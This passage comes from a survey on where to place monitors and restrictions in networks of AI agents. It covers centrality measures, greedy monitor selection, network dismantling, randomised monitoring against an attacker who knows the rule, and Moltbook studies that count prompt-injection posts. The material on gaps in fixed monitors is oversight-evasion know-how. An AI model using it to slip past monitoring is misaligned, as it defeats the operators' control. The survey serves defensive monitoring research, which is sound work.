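independent ones. Ten agents with the same model are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten with different models about 2.2.

Models from different companies can be even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company. Errors in work other than forecasting and trading may be less alike.

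Removing agents chosen by centrality cannot contain a failure that starts in every team at once. In the eighteen-agent example, if one agent in each team makes the same mistake and errors always spread within a team, every team ends up with the mistake whether or not the operator removes R. Position also matters less for monitoring, because any agent running the faulty model could reveal the problem. An operator would do better to monitor at least one agent per model and to run the monitor on a different model, since a monitor that shares the agents' blind spot may approve the error.

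## Choosing a set of monitors in networked control systems

Control engineers also have to choose where to put monitors. In a networked control system, such as a power grid, many units adjust to signals from their neighbours, so false data fed to one unit can disturb the others. *Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems* compares monitors chosen by centrality with the best possible monitor, which the tests of MAS-Shield did not do.

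### How far centrality falls short of the best monitor

Each node $i$ in the model has a state $x_i$, a number that keeps moving towards the states of the node's neighbours. An attacker adds a false signal $\zeta$ at some of the nodes:

$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}(x_j - x_i) + b_i\,\zeta$$

where $b_i$ is 1 for a node under attack and 0 for the rest. All states start at zero and would stay there without an attack. A monitor raises an alarm if its node's state strays too far from zero, so the attacker looks for the signal that disturbs the whole network most without setting off an alarm. The worst-case impact is the size of that disturbance:

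$$J(\mathcal{A},\mathcal{M}) = \max_{\zeta} \sum_i \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \quad \text{with } \lVert x_m \rVert^2 < \delta \text{ for all } m \in \mathcal{M} \text{ and } \lVert \zeta \rVert^2 \le E$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacked nodes, $\mathcal{M}$ the set of monitors, $\delta$ the alarm threshold and $E$ the limit on the signal's energy. The double bars stand for an average of squared values over time. The operator must place the monitors without knowing which nodes the attacker will choose, so the best set of monitors is the one that gives the lowest $J$ under the attacker's most harmful choice of $\mathcal{A}$.

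A slow signal moves all nodes by nearly the same amount, so a monitor at any node will detect it. A signal that keeps changing direction dies out over a few links, so it can disturb the nodes near its source while barely affecting a distant monitor. A good monitor is therefore close to every node that an attacker might use.

The experiments used random graphs of 10 to 20 nodes, with 30 graphs for each size and a 50% chance of a link between each pair of nodes. The attacker had one or two nodes and the operator had one monitor. The operator chose the monitor by degree, betweenness or closeness centrality, or by a combined method that took whichever of those three choices had the lowest worst-case impact.

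In graphs of 10 to 14 nodes, both the betweenness pick and the combined pick kept the impact within 10 per cent of the lowest possible in at least three quarters of the graphs. When the attacker had two nodes, the combined pick was the best monitor at least three quarters of the time. In graphs of 16 to 20 nodes, the gaps from the lowest possible impact mostly stayed under 15 per cent for these two methods, but grew more for degree and closeness. Using a single measure took about 90 per cent less computing time than finding the best monitor, and the combined method took about 70 per cent less.

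The combined method cannot do worse than the best of the three measures, because it tests each pick in the attack model before choosing. MAS-Shield's summed score lacks this safeguard. An operator with a usable model of how errors spread could copy the combined method with little extra work.

Degree and closeness could hardly have ranked the nodes differently in these graphs. If all nodes are within two steps of each other, a node's total distance to the others is $2(n-1)$ minus its degree, so both measures give the same ranking. In a random graph of 20 nodes with half of the possible links, about 99.7 per cent of pairs are within two steps. The study is therefore close to a comparison of betweenness with one other measure.

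None of the random graphs is modular by design, since every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link. The study's other example is a standard test model of a power system with 14 buses (junctions) and 20 lines. All three measures picked bus 4, although bus 2 was the best monitor. The gap between bus 4 and bus 2 was under 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for bus 8. Splitting this system into three groups gives a modularity $Q$ of 0.40, but *Empirical determination of the optimum attack for fragmentation of modular networks* (de Abreu, da Cunha and Gonçalves, 2018) reports that chance alone can produce values up to about 0.5 in random networks. In a graph with strong communities, a monitor in one community would be far from attacks in the others, so the choice of measure could matter more than it did here.

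### Why the top of a ranking can be a poor set

The study used only one monitor, so it could not test how well centrality chooses a set. For a larger budget of $k$ monitors, its method chooses the set with the highest total centrality score, which is the $k$ highest-scoring nodes. This total ignores overlap between monitors. Radicchi and Castellano describe the same problem for nodes that start a contagion.

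Communities make this worse. Suppose a system has one fully linked team of twenty agents and four fully linked teams of ten, with only a few links between teams. Ranking by degree would put the first twenty monitors in the largest team. One monitor would receive messages from all its teammates, so the other nineteen would add almost nothing, and the remaining forty agents would have no monitor in their teams. Five monitors, one per team, would put all sixty agents within one step of a monitor. This example fits Holme's finding that spacing matters more than centrality when choosing a set of nodes.

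### Adding the monitor that helps most

A better method is a greedy algorithm, which chooses one monitor at a time and always takes the agent that adds most to the monitors already chosen. In the eighteen-agent example, if the goal is to cover as many agents as possible within one step, it starts with gateway A. Any agent in team B or C then adds five more, so one monitor goes to each of those teams and all eighteen agents are covered.

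The greedy algorithm has a guarantee if the value $f(S)$ of a set of monitors $S$ meets three conditions. It must never be negative, and adding a monitor must never lower it. It must also have diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity: a monitor adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains the small one. *Submodular Function Maximization*, a survey, gives the result that Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 for a budget that limits only the number of choices. After $\ell$ greedy choices,

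$$f(S_\ell) \ge \left(1 - e^{-\ell/k}\right) \max_{|S| \le k} f(S)$$

A greedy set of $\ell = k$ monitors achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63 per cent, of the value of the best set of $k$. With $\ell = 2k$, it achieves at least 86 per cent of that value.

Adding all $k$ members of the best set to the current set would close the gap in value between the two sets. Because returns diminish, at least one of those members would close at least $1/k$ of the gap on its own, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $k$ choices, at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the gap is left, which is less than $1/e$. With three monitors, the greedy set is guaranteed at least 70 per cent of the best set's value. If the operator also caps the number of monitors in each team, the guarantee drops to half.

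The greedy set often scores well above the guaranteed minimum, though it is not always the best set. Suppose the operator of the eighteen agents wants a monitor close to every agent. Each agent earns four points, the longest distance in the graph, minus its distance to the nearest monitor. The greedy method first picks the relay R, which scores 41 points. It then adds an agent from team A and one from B or C, which brings the total to 53. The best set, the three gateways, scores 57, so the greedy set reaches 93 per cent of the best value. The three agents with the highest degree score only 39.

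Leskovec, Krause and colleagues (2007), in *Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks*, applied this approach to detection. They started from outbreaks instead of centrality. In lecture slides on the problem, Leskovec (2017) writes the value of a set of monitors as

$$f(S) = \sum_i P(i)\, f_i(S)$$

where $P(i)$ is the probability of outbreak $i$ and $f_i(S)$ is the reward for detecting it with the monitors in $S$. The reward can depend on how early the monitors detect the outbreak, whether they detect it at all or how many people it infects first. To calculate it, one needs a record of when each outbreak reached each node. For blogs, the slides suggest collecting posts and following the links between them.

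An operator of AI agents could build such a record from past errors, or by planting test errors, as Xie and colleagues did, and noting the round in which each error reached each agent. Unlike a plain communication graph, the record would reflect which agents are hard to convince and which links agents rarely use. It may be less useful for a new kind of error, which could take a different route.

Leskovec and colleagues show that many realistic detection goals have diminishing returns, so the gain from adding a node never grows as more nodes are chosen. Their algorithm can therefore skip any node whose old gain is already below the best recalculated one. It was 700 times faster than a simple greedy algorithm, which recalculates the gain from every node at every step.

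Leskovec and colleagues also give a way to check any set of monitors, however the operator chose it. Because of diminishing returns, the best set of $k$ monitors cannot score more than the current set plus the $k$ largest gains still available. In the example with points for distance, the greedy set scores 53, and each of the five agents in the team without a monitor would add 5 points. The best three monitors can therefore score at most 53 + 15 = 68, so the operator knows that the greedy set achieves at least 77.9 per cent of the best score without finding the best set.

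The guarantee does not cover the worst-case goal of the control study. Suppose the operator of the eighteen agents cares only about whether the monitors would catch the worst-placed error within one step. One or two monitors always leave a team uncovered, so they score zero, but adding a third can cover every team. The gain from adding a monitor can therefore grow instead of shrinking, and a greedy algorithm has no basis for its first choice because any monitor alone scores zero.

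### Removing the nodes that join modules

Removals can also have increasing returns. If the eighteen-agent graph had a second relay beside R, removing one relay would separate no agents, but removing both would separate all three teams. In the original one-relay graph, greedy removal lowers the mean spread to 5.0 when three agents are removed and 4.7 when four are. This is slightly better than choosing by betweenness (5.1 and 4.9) but worse than the best sets (4.6 and 4.1).

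Without a guarantee, researchers rely on methods that work well in tests. *Complex networks vulnerability to module-based attacks* (da Cunha, González-Avella and Gonçalves, 2015) describes a method that uses software to find the communities and then removes only nodes with links to other communities, in order of betweenness. It skips a node if earlier removals have cut all its outside links. In the eighteen-agent graph, the method would remove R and stop, because the gateways would no longer have outside links.

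The gain was largest in the power grid of the western United States, which has 4,941 nodes. Removing 164 nodes by this method left no connected group of 197 or more nodes, whereas removing 164 by degree or betweenness left more than 3,800 connected. The method beat betweenness in all ten networks that da Cunha and colleagues tested, but had only a small advantage in a Facebook network with a $Q$ of 0.80. Most of the bridges in that network were also the nodes with the highest degree, so ranking by degree found them too.

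These comparisons calculated centrality once, before the first removal. Recalculating it after each removal is a fairer test because it also accounts for overlap. *Performance of attack strategies on modular networks* (da Cunha and Gonçalves, 2016) compared the module-based method with recalculated rankings on artificial networks of 1,000 nodes. In the most modular networks, the module-based method clearly beat recalculated degree and did about as well as recalculated betweenness, over which its main advantage was speed.

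*NetBreaker* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of recalculating on 185 real networks. The table gives the median share of nodes that each method had to remove before the largest connected group fell to 10 per cent of the network.

| Measure | Ranked once | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 20.0% | 16.1% |
| Betweenness | 23.4% | 10.3% |

Betweenness needed more removals than degree when nodes were ranked once, but far fewer when the scores were recalculated after each removal. However, the medians cover only the networks on which a method finished, and recalculated betweenness finished on 67 per cent of the networks and on none with more than 100,000 nodes. CoreHD, which repeatedly removes the highest-degree node from the part of the network left after trimming dead ends, finished on all of them with a median of 10.7 per cent. An operator who ranks agents by betweenness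 should therefore recalculate the scores after each choice. Recalculating does not help in the eighteen-agent graph, because every agent's betweenness is zero once R is removed.

De Abreu and colleagues measured how close such methods come to the best set. They generated 157 networks of 100 nodes, with $Q$ between 0.57 and 0.85, and tried all 75 million ways to remove five nodes from each. Below a $Q$ of about 0.7, module-based removal, recalculated betweenness and a third method did little better than removing random nodes, although much better sets existed. Above 0.7, recalculated betweenness did best of the three, and at the highest values of $Q$ both it and module-based removal came close to the best set. No node had more than six links, so these networks had no large hubs.

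Degree can be the better choice when communities are weak. In *Modularity affects the robustness of scale-free model and real-world social networks*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2021) rewired networks with hubs and 10,000 nodes into five increasingly separate modules. They ranked the nodes once, before removing any. Removing nodes by betweenness broke up the networks faster than removing them by degree only when fewer than about 1.6 per cent of links ran between modules, which corresponds to a modularity $Q$ of roughly 0.78.

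Betweenness did better than degree in seven of twelve real networks, degree did better in three, and the two measures tied in the other two. Nguyen and colleagues' figures don't support their supposition that the seven are the more modular networks. The seven include the three networks with the lowest modularity $Q$ (0.25, 0.34 and 0.37), while the three where degree did better have a $Q$ of about 0.64 to 0.66. An operator therefore cannot choose between the two measures using $Q$ alone.

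Even in networks without planted communities, the evidence is mixed. In *Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested removal methods on three kinds of artificial network and eleven communication backbones. Eigenvector centrality was no better than random removal, and other methods were faster and more effective than betweenness.

Removing the nodes with the most links to other communities can break up a network with far fewer removals than removing the nodes with the highest degree. In *Exploring the landscape of community-based dismantling strategies* (2022), an earlier version of their study of film actors and e-mail, Musciotto and Miccichè had to remove 8.7 per cent of nodes this way to break up the network of actors in films of 2009, against 23 per cent by degree. The e-mail network took 34 per cent, against 46 per cent by degree. In random networks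 with hubs but no real communities, the community method needed only about a tenth fewer removals than degree.

These methods depend on finding the right communities. Wandelt, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Community Detection Boosts Network Dismantling on Real-World Networks*, joined two dense groups of 100 nodes by ten links and deliberately assigned some nodes to the wrong group. The more nodes they misassigned, the worse the removals worked. On six of nine large real networks, their community-based methods were the best of those tested, but the comparison excluded recalculated betweenness because it was too slow.

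An operator can also cut links and leave the agents running. *Network dismantling with community-based edge percolation* (Boccaletti, 2026) uses communities to find the critical links and reports improvements of up to 31 per cent over rival methods in the share of links to remove. In the eighteen-agent graph, cutting R's links to gateways A and B would leave groups of 7, 5 and 6 agents and a mean spread of 6.1. Removing R instead would give a slightly lower mean spread of 5.8. Cutting the two links keeps all eighteen agents working, and R can still serve team C.

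### When an attacker knows the rule

An adversary who knows how the operator selects agents can work through agents that the rule leaves out. The control study evaluates each monitor against the most harmful attack, so the result holds even if the attacker knows where the monitor is. But its method produces a fixed choice, which is a weakness when the budget is too small to cover every team.

A single monitor in a fixed position cannot catch errors from all eighteen agents within one step. If the operator picks one of the three gateways at random to monitor for each task, the monitor catches an error within one step at least a third of the time, wherever the error starts. No other placement of one monitor guarantees more, because an attacker could pick a team at random and start the error at an ordinary member, and no single monitor covers ordinary members of two teams. Monitoring two gateways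 picked at random raises the guarantee to two thirds. With three monitors, the operator can cover every gateway and does not need to randomise.

The chance of catching an error depends on which agents the operator draws from. A monitor picked uniformly at random from all eighteen agents would catch an error that starts at R only 4 times in 18 (22 per cent), because only R and the three gateways are within one step of R.

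Randomising the monitor's position catches fewer accidental errors. If an error is equally likely to start at any agent, a monitor fixed on gateway A catches 44 per cent of errors within one step, while a monitor on a randomly chosen gateway catches 37 per cent. An operator who worries mainly about accidental errors is therefore better off keeping the monitor on gateway A, while one who expects deliberate attacks has reason to accept the lower average detection rate.

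## Moltbook: measured centrality in a network of AI agents

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents, laid out like Reddit. Agents post in topic-specific communities called submolts and comment and vote on each other's posts, while people may only watch. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. Because the posts are public, researchers could work out which agents respond to which others and calculate centrality for thousands of agents outside the laboratory.

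By 12 February, Moltbook had over 2.6 million registered agents (Li, Ma and colleagues, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, 2026). De Marzo, Marin and Garcia counted only about 185,000 active agents, which had written over 4 million posts and 19 million comments (*Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, 2026, revised in October). Activity peaked in the second week and then declined (*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, 2026). Meta bought the site on 10 March (*The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, 2026), and it is still running.

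### How much people directed the agents

*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) describes the site as a hybrid of humans and AI because people create the agents and write their instructions. At first, Moltbook had no way to check that an AI had written a post. In February it added a test meant to keep humans out.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) estimated human involvement from how regularly agents posted. An agent that runs on a timer posts at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting it. By this measure, 36.9 per cent of authors were irregular. A security breach forced the site offline on 31 January, and operators had to log their agents in again. Among authors who posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7 per cent were irregular, as would be expected if operators were prompting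 their agents by hand. This evidence is indirect, since an agent that reacts to events may also post irregularly. The posts that made Moltbook famous, such as claims of consciousness and an invented religion, came overwhelmingly from agents with strong signs of direct human prompting. Human prompting may therefore account for part of an agent's high centrality.

### What a link means

In Li and colleagues' graph, a comment creates a directed link from the commenter to the author of the post, and a reply creates one from the replying agent to the commenter it answers. The text of a comment travels in the direction of the link. But the commenter has usually read the post first, so the post's influence travels in the opposite direction.

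In-degree counts the agents that responded to an agent, and out-degree counts the agents it responded to. In-degree is the relevant measure for a moderator worried about harmful posts, and out-degree for one worried about harmful comments. PageRank, calculated on the links as they stand, favours authors whose commenters also attract comments, so it suits a search for influential posts. Finding influential commenters would require reversing the links first. Betweenness stays the same if every link is reversed, because each shortest path then runs the other way.

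The graph also leaves out a lot of influence, because an agent that reads a post and acts on it without commenting creates no link. Nor does a path in the graph prove that information travelled along it. If agent A comments on B's post about trading, and B once commented on C's poem, the graph has a path from A to C even if nothing C wrote reached A. Betweenness is calculated entirely from such paths, so it is harder to interpret here than in a team whose agents pass work to each other.

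### Top tens under four measures

The graph covers English-language posts up to 4 February and has 22,021 agents and 209,504 links. The median agent has five links. FinallyOffline, the account of a culture publication, responded to 16,766 agents, or 76 per cent of the network. eudaemon_0 received responses from 1,244 agents, the most of any author.

Li and colleagues list the top ten agents by PageRank and the top fifteen by each of the other measures. The table compares the top ten from each list and includes Spearman's $\rho$ over all agents for the three pairs of measures where they report it.

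| Measures | Spearman's $\rho$ | Agents in both top tens | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-degree and out-degree | 0.42 | 1 | 0.05 |
| In-degree and betweenness | 0.60 | 3 | 0.18 |
| Out-degree and betweenness | 0.90 | 5 | 0.33 |
| PageRank and in-degree | – | 8 | 0.67 |
| PageRank and betweenness | – | 3 | 0.18 |
| PageRank and out-degree | – | 1 | 0.05 |

The top-ten lists for the four centrality measures contain 24 different agents, and only eudaemon_0 appears in all four. Although out-degree and betweenness have a correlation of 0.90, they share only five of their top ten agents, much as degree and betweenness did in some of the router networks.

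PageRank and in-degree are nearly interchangeable here. Lily and Delamain, the only two agents in the top ten by PageRank alone, are in the top fifteen by in-degree. Both measures can differ greatly from the others. SelfOrigin ranks seventh by PageRank and third by in-degree because 752 agents responded to it, but it responded to only two. Few shortest paths can continue through an agent with two outgoing links, and SelfOrigin is not among the top fifteen by betweenness or out-degree.

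FinallyOffline is the reverse case. Its links in both directions add up to 16,879, so only 113 agents responded to it, yet it has the highest betweenness in the network. Any agent that comments on one of its posts is two steps from three quarters of all agents. Such shortcuts probably explain much of the correlation between out-degree and betweenness.

Ignoring the direction of links means adding each agent's in-degree and out-degree. This gives nearly the same top ten as out-degree alone, because the largest out-degree is more than thirteen times the largest in-degree. Widely read agents that seldom comment, such as SelfOrigin, would drop out of the top ten.

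*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper split in a separate collection of Moltbook data. The study used HITS, which gives each agent a hub score and an authority score. Agents score high as hubs if they comment on good authorities, and high as authorities if good hubs comment on them. No agent was among both the top twenty hubs and the top twenty authorities.

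Betweenness is also concentrated in fewer agents than degree. In a 30-day graph of 11,874 agents, *MoltGraph* (2026) found that the top 1 per cent held 46 per cent of all betweenness, while the corresponding share for degree was 10 to 12 per cent. Monitoring or restricting a few agents can therefore cover much of the network's betweenness, but that does not mean it would prevent much of the harm.

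### How modular the network is

Li and colleagues found 18 communities with label propagation, in which each agent repeatedly adopts the label most common among its neighbours. On the same data, a greedy method for finding partitions with high modularity found 109. Their methods section names a third algorithm, Louvain. They do not report $Q$, and the number of communities alone does not show how strongly they are separated.

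Hou and Ji offer a better test. They collected the comments and replies available on 2 February, covering 17,417 agents, and ignored the direction of links when looking for communities. They then compared the network with randomly rewired versions that kept every agent's in-degree and out-degree. The real network had substantially higher modularity than the rewired ones, so a few very active accounts do not fully explain its communities. Its communities were also more equal in size than those in the rewired networks.

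The reported values of $Q$ range from 0.299 to 0.90, mostly because the studies define links differently. The May 2026 value comes from *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | What links two agents | Agents | Communities | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | A comment on a post | 14,067 | 56 | 0.299 |
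| Ting and colleagues | Interaction through posts and comments | About 380 | – | 0.352 |
| Price and colleagues | Posting in the same submolt | 9,999 | 79 | 0.653 |
| Price and colleagues | Posting in the same submolt, large submolts left out | 804 | 99 | 0.90 |

Two agents can post in the same submolt without exchanging a message, so the two highest $Q$ values do not describe a communication graph. They also depend heavily on what the researchers excluded. The submolt "general" held 70 per cent of the posts that Li and colleagues analysed. When Price and colleagues removed every submolt with more than 100 members, only small, separate groups remained, and $Q$ rose to 0.90.

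The two lower values are not directly comparable either. Price and colleagues used a version of $Q$ that subtracts twice the share of links expected by chance, to find smaller communities. With the standard formula, the same division would score above 0.299. Ting and colleagues collected 3,050 of the 10,000 posts they wanted, along with 5,839 comments, because the site limits download speed. They do not state the number of agents, but dividing their average degree of 4.164 by their density of 0.011 gives about 380. In a sample this small and sparse, a $Q$ of 0.352 may be due to chance, since de Abreu and colleagues report values up to about 0.5 for random networks.

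Communities seem fairly weak in the comment graph. Price and colleagues found that 69.6 per cent of its links run between communities, compared with 9 per cent in the example of ten teams with one link between each pair. Measures therefore probably pick different agents on Moltbook mainly because of the direction of links, not the communities. In the shared-submolt graph, which has stronger communities and undirected links, degree and betweenness still share only four of their top ten agents, an overlap of 0.25. Communities may well explain more of the disagreement there.

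### Ten monitors or ten restrictions

The next table shows how many of the network's 209,504 links would be affected if a moderator closely monitored or restricted the ten agents ranked highest by each measure. Some counts are ranges because the published lists omit some agents' in-degree or out-degree. A missing value can be no higher than the lowest value in the list.

| Top ten by | Links pointing to the ten | Links starting from the ten |
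|---|---|---|
| In-degree | 3.5% | 1.7 to 2.8% |
| PageRank | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Out-degree | 0.9 to 2.6% | 24% |
| Betweenness | 1.6 to 2.9% | 21% |

If the moderator wants to stop harmful comments, out-degree is the obvious choice. Blocking comments from the top ten agents by out-degree would remove 24 per cent of all links, against 1.7 per cent for the top ten by PageRank. The top ten by betweenness would do nearly as well as the out-degree list. The two lists share only five agents, but these include FinallyOffline and Editor-in-Chief, which together are the source of almost 15 per cent of the links.

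For harmful posts, in-degree and PageRank are better and give almost the same result. But even the ten authors who receive the most links get only 3.5 per cent of the total, so restricting them would leave most of the discussion untouched. The moderator should first decide whether posts or comments are the greater danger. After that, choosing between the two measures that suit the task makes little difference by this count.

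Monitoring an agent can also reveal what other agents write. The ten agents chosen by PageRank together responded to at most 3,666 agents, or 17 per cent of the network, whereas FinallyOffline alone responded to 76 per cent. A monitor on FinallyOffline would detect a harmful post only if it could see what the account reads or if the account repeated the harmful part in its comment. Moltbook's owner can read every post directly and so has little need for this method, which could be more useful to an outsider with access to only a few agents.

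It may also be better to allocate the budget by operator than by account. Editor-in-Chief's profile describes it as the editorial voice of FinallyOffline, so the two probably have the same operator. Dealing with that operator once would free a place for another agent. An operator whose account is blocked may also be able to open a new one.

A high centrality score can lead a moderator to a campaign, though it is not evidence of harm. In Price and colleagues' data, MizukiAI ranks third by PageRank. They found one of its post titles 413 times and suspect coordinated promotion or spam. Centrality is less useful against a group of similar accounts. Price and colleagues also found a tight cluster of 14 accounts promoting the cryptocurrency Nano, but none of the accounts with Nano's ticker symbol in their names is among the top twenty by PageRank. Restricting one of them would also leave the others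 free to continue.

*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* contains 9,247 posts with prompt injection, text written to take control of an AI system that reads it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) distinguishes 74 classes of malicious activity on Moltbook. A centrality ranking helps against these only if central agents write harmful material or help it spread.

No study has restricted or monitored Moltbook agents chosen by centrality and measured the effect. Researchers could delete agents from the recorded graph, but that would show only how the remaining links connect. The public data do not show which agents read a post, believed it or acted on it. Nor do they show how other agents would respond if an author were restricted. They might comment less or turn to the next most popular author, who could be no safer.

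### Whether a ranking lasts

A list of central agents can go out of date quickly when most agents leave. *Form Without Function* (2026) followed 53,809 agents with at least five posts or comments and found that 92.7 per cent were inactive by the end of 40 days. The study counted an agent as inactive after two days of silence, so the figure includes agents that post once a week. In Price and colleagues' data, the median time between an account's first and last action was 2.48 minutes, partly because 46 per cent of accounts acted only once.

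Agents that arrived early lasted longer and attracted more attention. The earliest quarter of posting agents received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, and the latest quarter received 1.9. A few extremely popular posts raised the early agents' average, and the medians were 21 and 1. The early agents also had more days to collect votes. The set of leading agents plausibly changes more slowly than the rest, but these results do not establish that leading agents keep their places.

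The PageRank top tens from Li and colleagues, with data up to 4 February, and Price and colleagues, with data up to 8 February, share only eudaemon_0, Senator_Tommy and Ronin, an overlap of 0.18. Much of the difference must come from how the researchers collected the data. The later study has only 20,040 posts, compared with 122,438 in the earlier one, and includes at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments. Its PageRank also gives more weight to agents that comment on the same author repeatedly. In the later data, eudaemon_0 still ranked first but received comments from only 423 agents, about a third of the number in the earlier data. A moderator with incomplete data could therefore pick a largely different ten even if no agent's position had changed.

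The network's overall shape seems to last longer than any agent's place in it. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) studied 174,458 agents from January to March and found that the average number of agents in a discussion fell after the launch phase. The paper attributes the lasting pattern to how the site organises interaction rather than to limits in the agents' abilities.

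*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, from July 2026, studied how hubs emerge when agents choose their own contacts. Each network began with four unconnected agents, two of each type, and grew for 100 steps. The types differed in their underlying model or their assigned role. Agents of a type that had already communicated a lot were more likely to appear as possible contacts, and the receiving agent decided how strong each new link should be. If $\theta_t$ is one type's share of all communication up to step $t$, and $\Delta_{t+1}$ is its share of the communication added in the next step, then

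$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{t+1}\left(\Delta_{t+1} - \theta_t\right)$$

The paper proves that this share settles at a stable level. The proof assumes that the average dynamics have exactly one stable level, so it does not rule out networks where chance events early on determine which type leads. The shares settle partly because old links never expire. After 99 steps, one more step can change a share by at most one percentage point, even if all new communication goes to the other type. An operator who wants to detect new hubs should therefore calculate centrality from recent messages as well as the whole record.

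The result suggests that an agent's role may predict its importance for longer than its current rank does, although it concerns types of agent, and individual agents of the same type could still swap ranks. Agents told to explain answers generally became more influential than agents told to verify them, even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model.

In the same experiments, the researchers tested a mild form of restriction by weakening the links from explainers to verifiers. This modestly increased the share of correct answers when the dominant agents were the less capable ones, but a similar reduction lowered it when they were the more capable ones. An operator who knew only the agents' centrality could not have predicted which effect would occur.

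### How Moltbook differs from a company's own agents

Moltbook's agents have many owners and no common task, and most rarely hold a conversation. Li and colleagues counted only four replies for every 100 comments, and 12.9 per cent of the links in their network had a link in the opposite direction. Price and colleagues, who left out replies to comments, put that share at about 1 per cent.

In a company's deployment, a worker that receives a task normally reports back, so in-degree and out-degree would be much closer. That would remove the largest source of disagreement between centrality measures on Moltbook. The remaining disagreement would depend more on teams and the agents that connect them, as in the eighteen-agent example. A one-way pipeline would be an exception, because the direction of its links matters much more.

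A company also knows things that Moltbook researchers have to guess, such as which agents received a message, who controls them and what tools they can use. It can keep the same agents in the same roles for months, so its rankings may stay accurate for longer. Moltbook more closely resembles the open markets that Tomašev and colleagues describe, where agents with different owners come and go. In such a market, an operator would have to update its ranking often and account for owners who control several agents.
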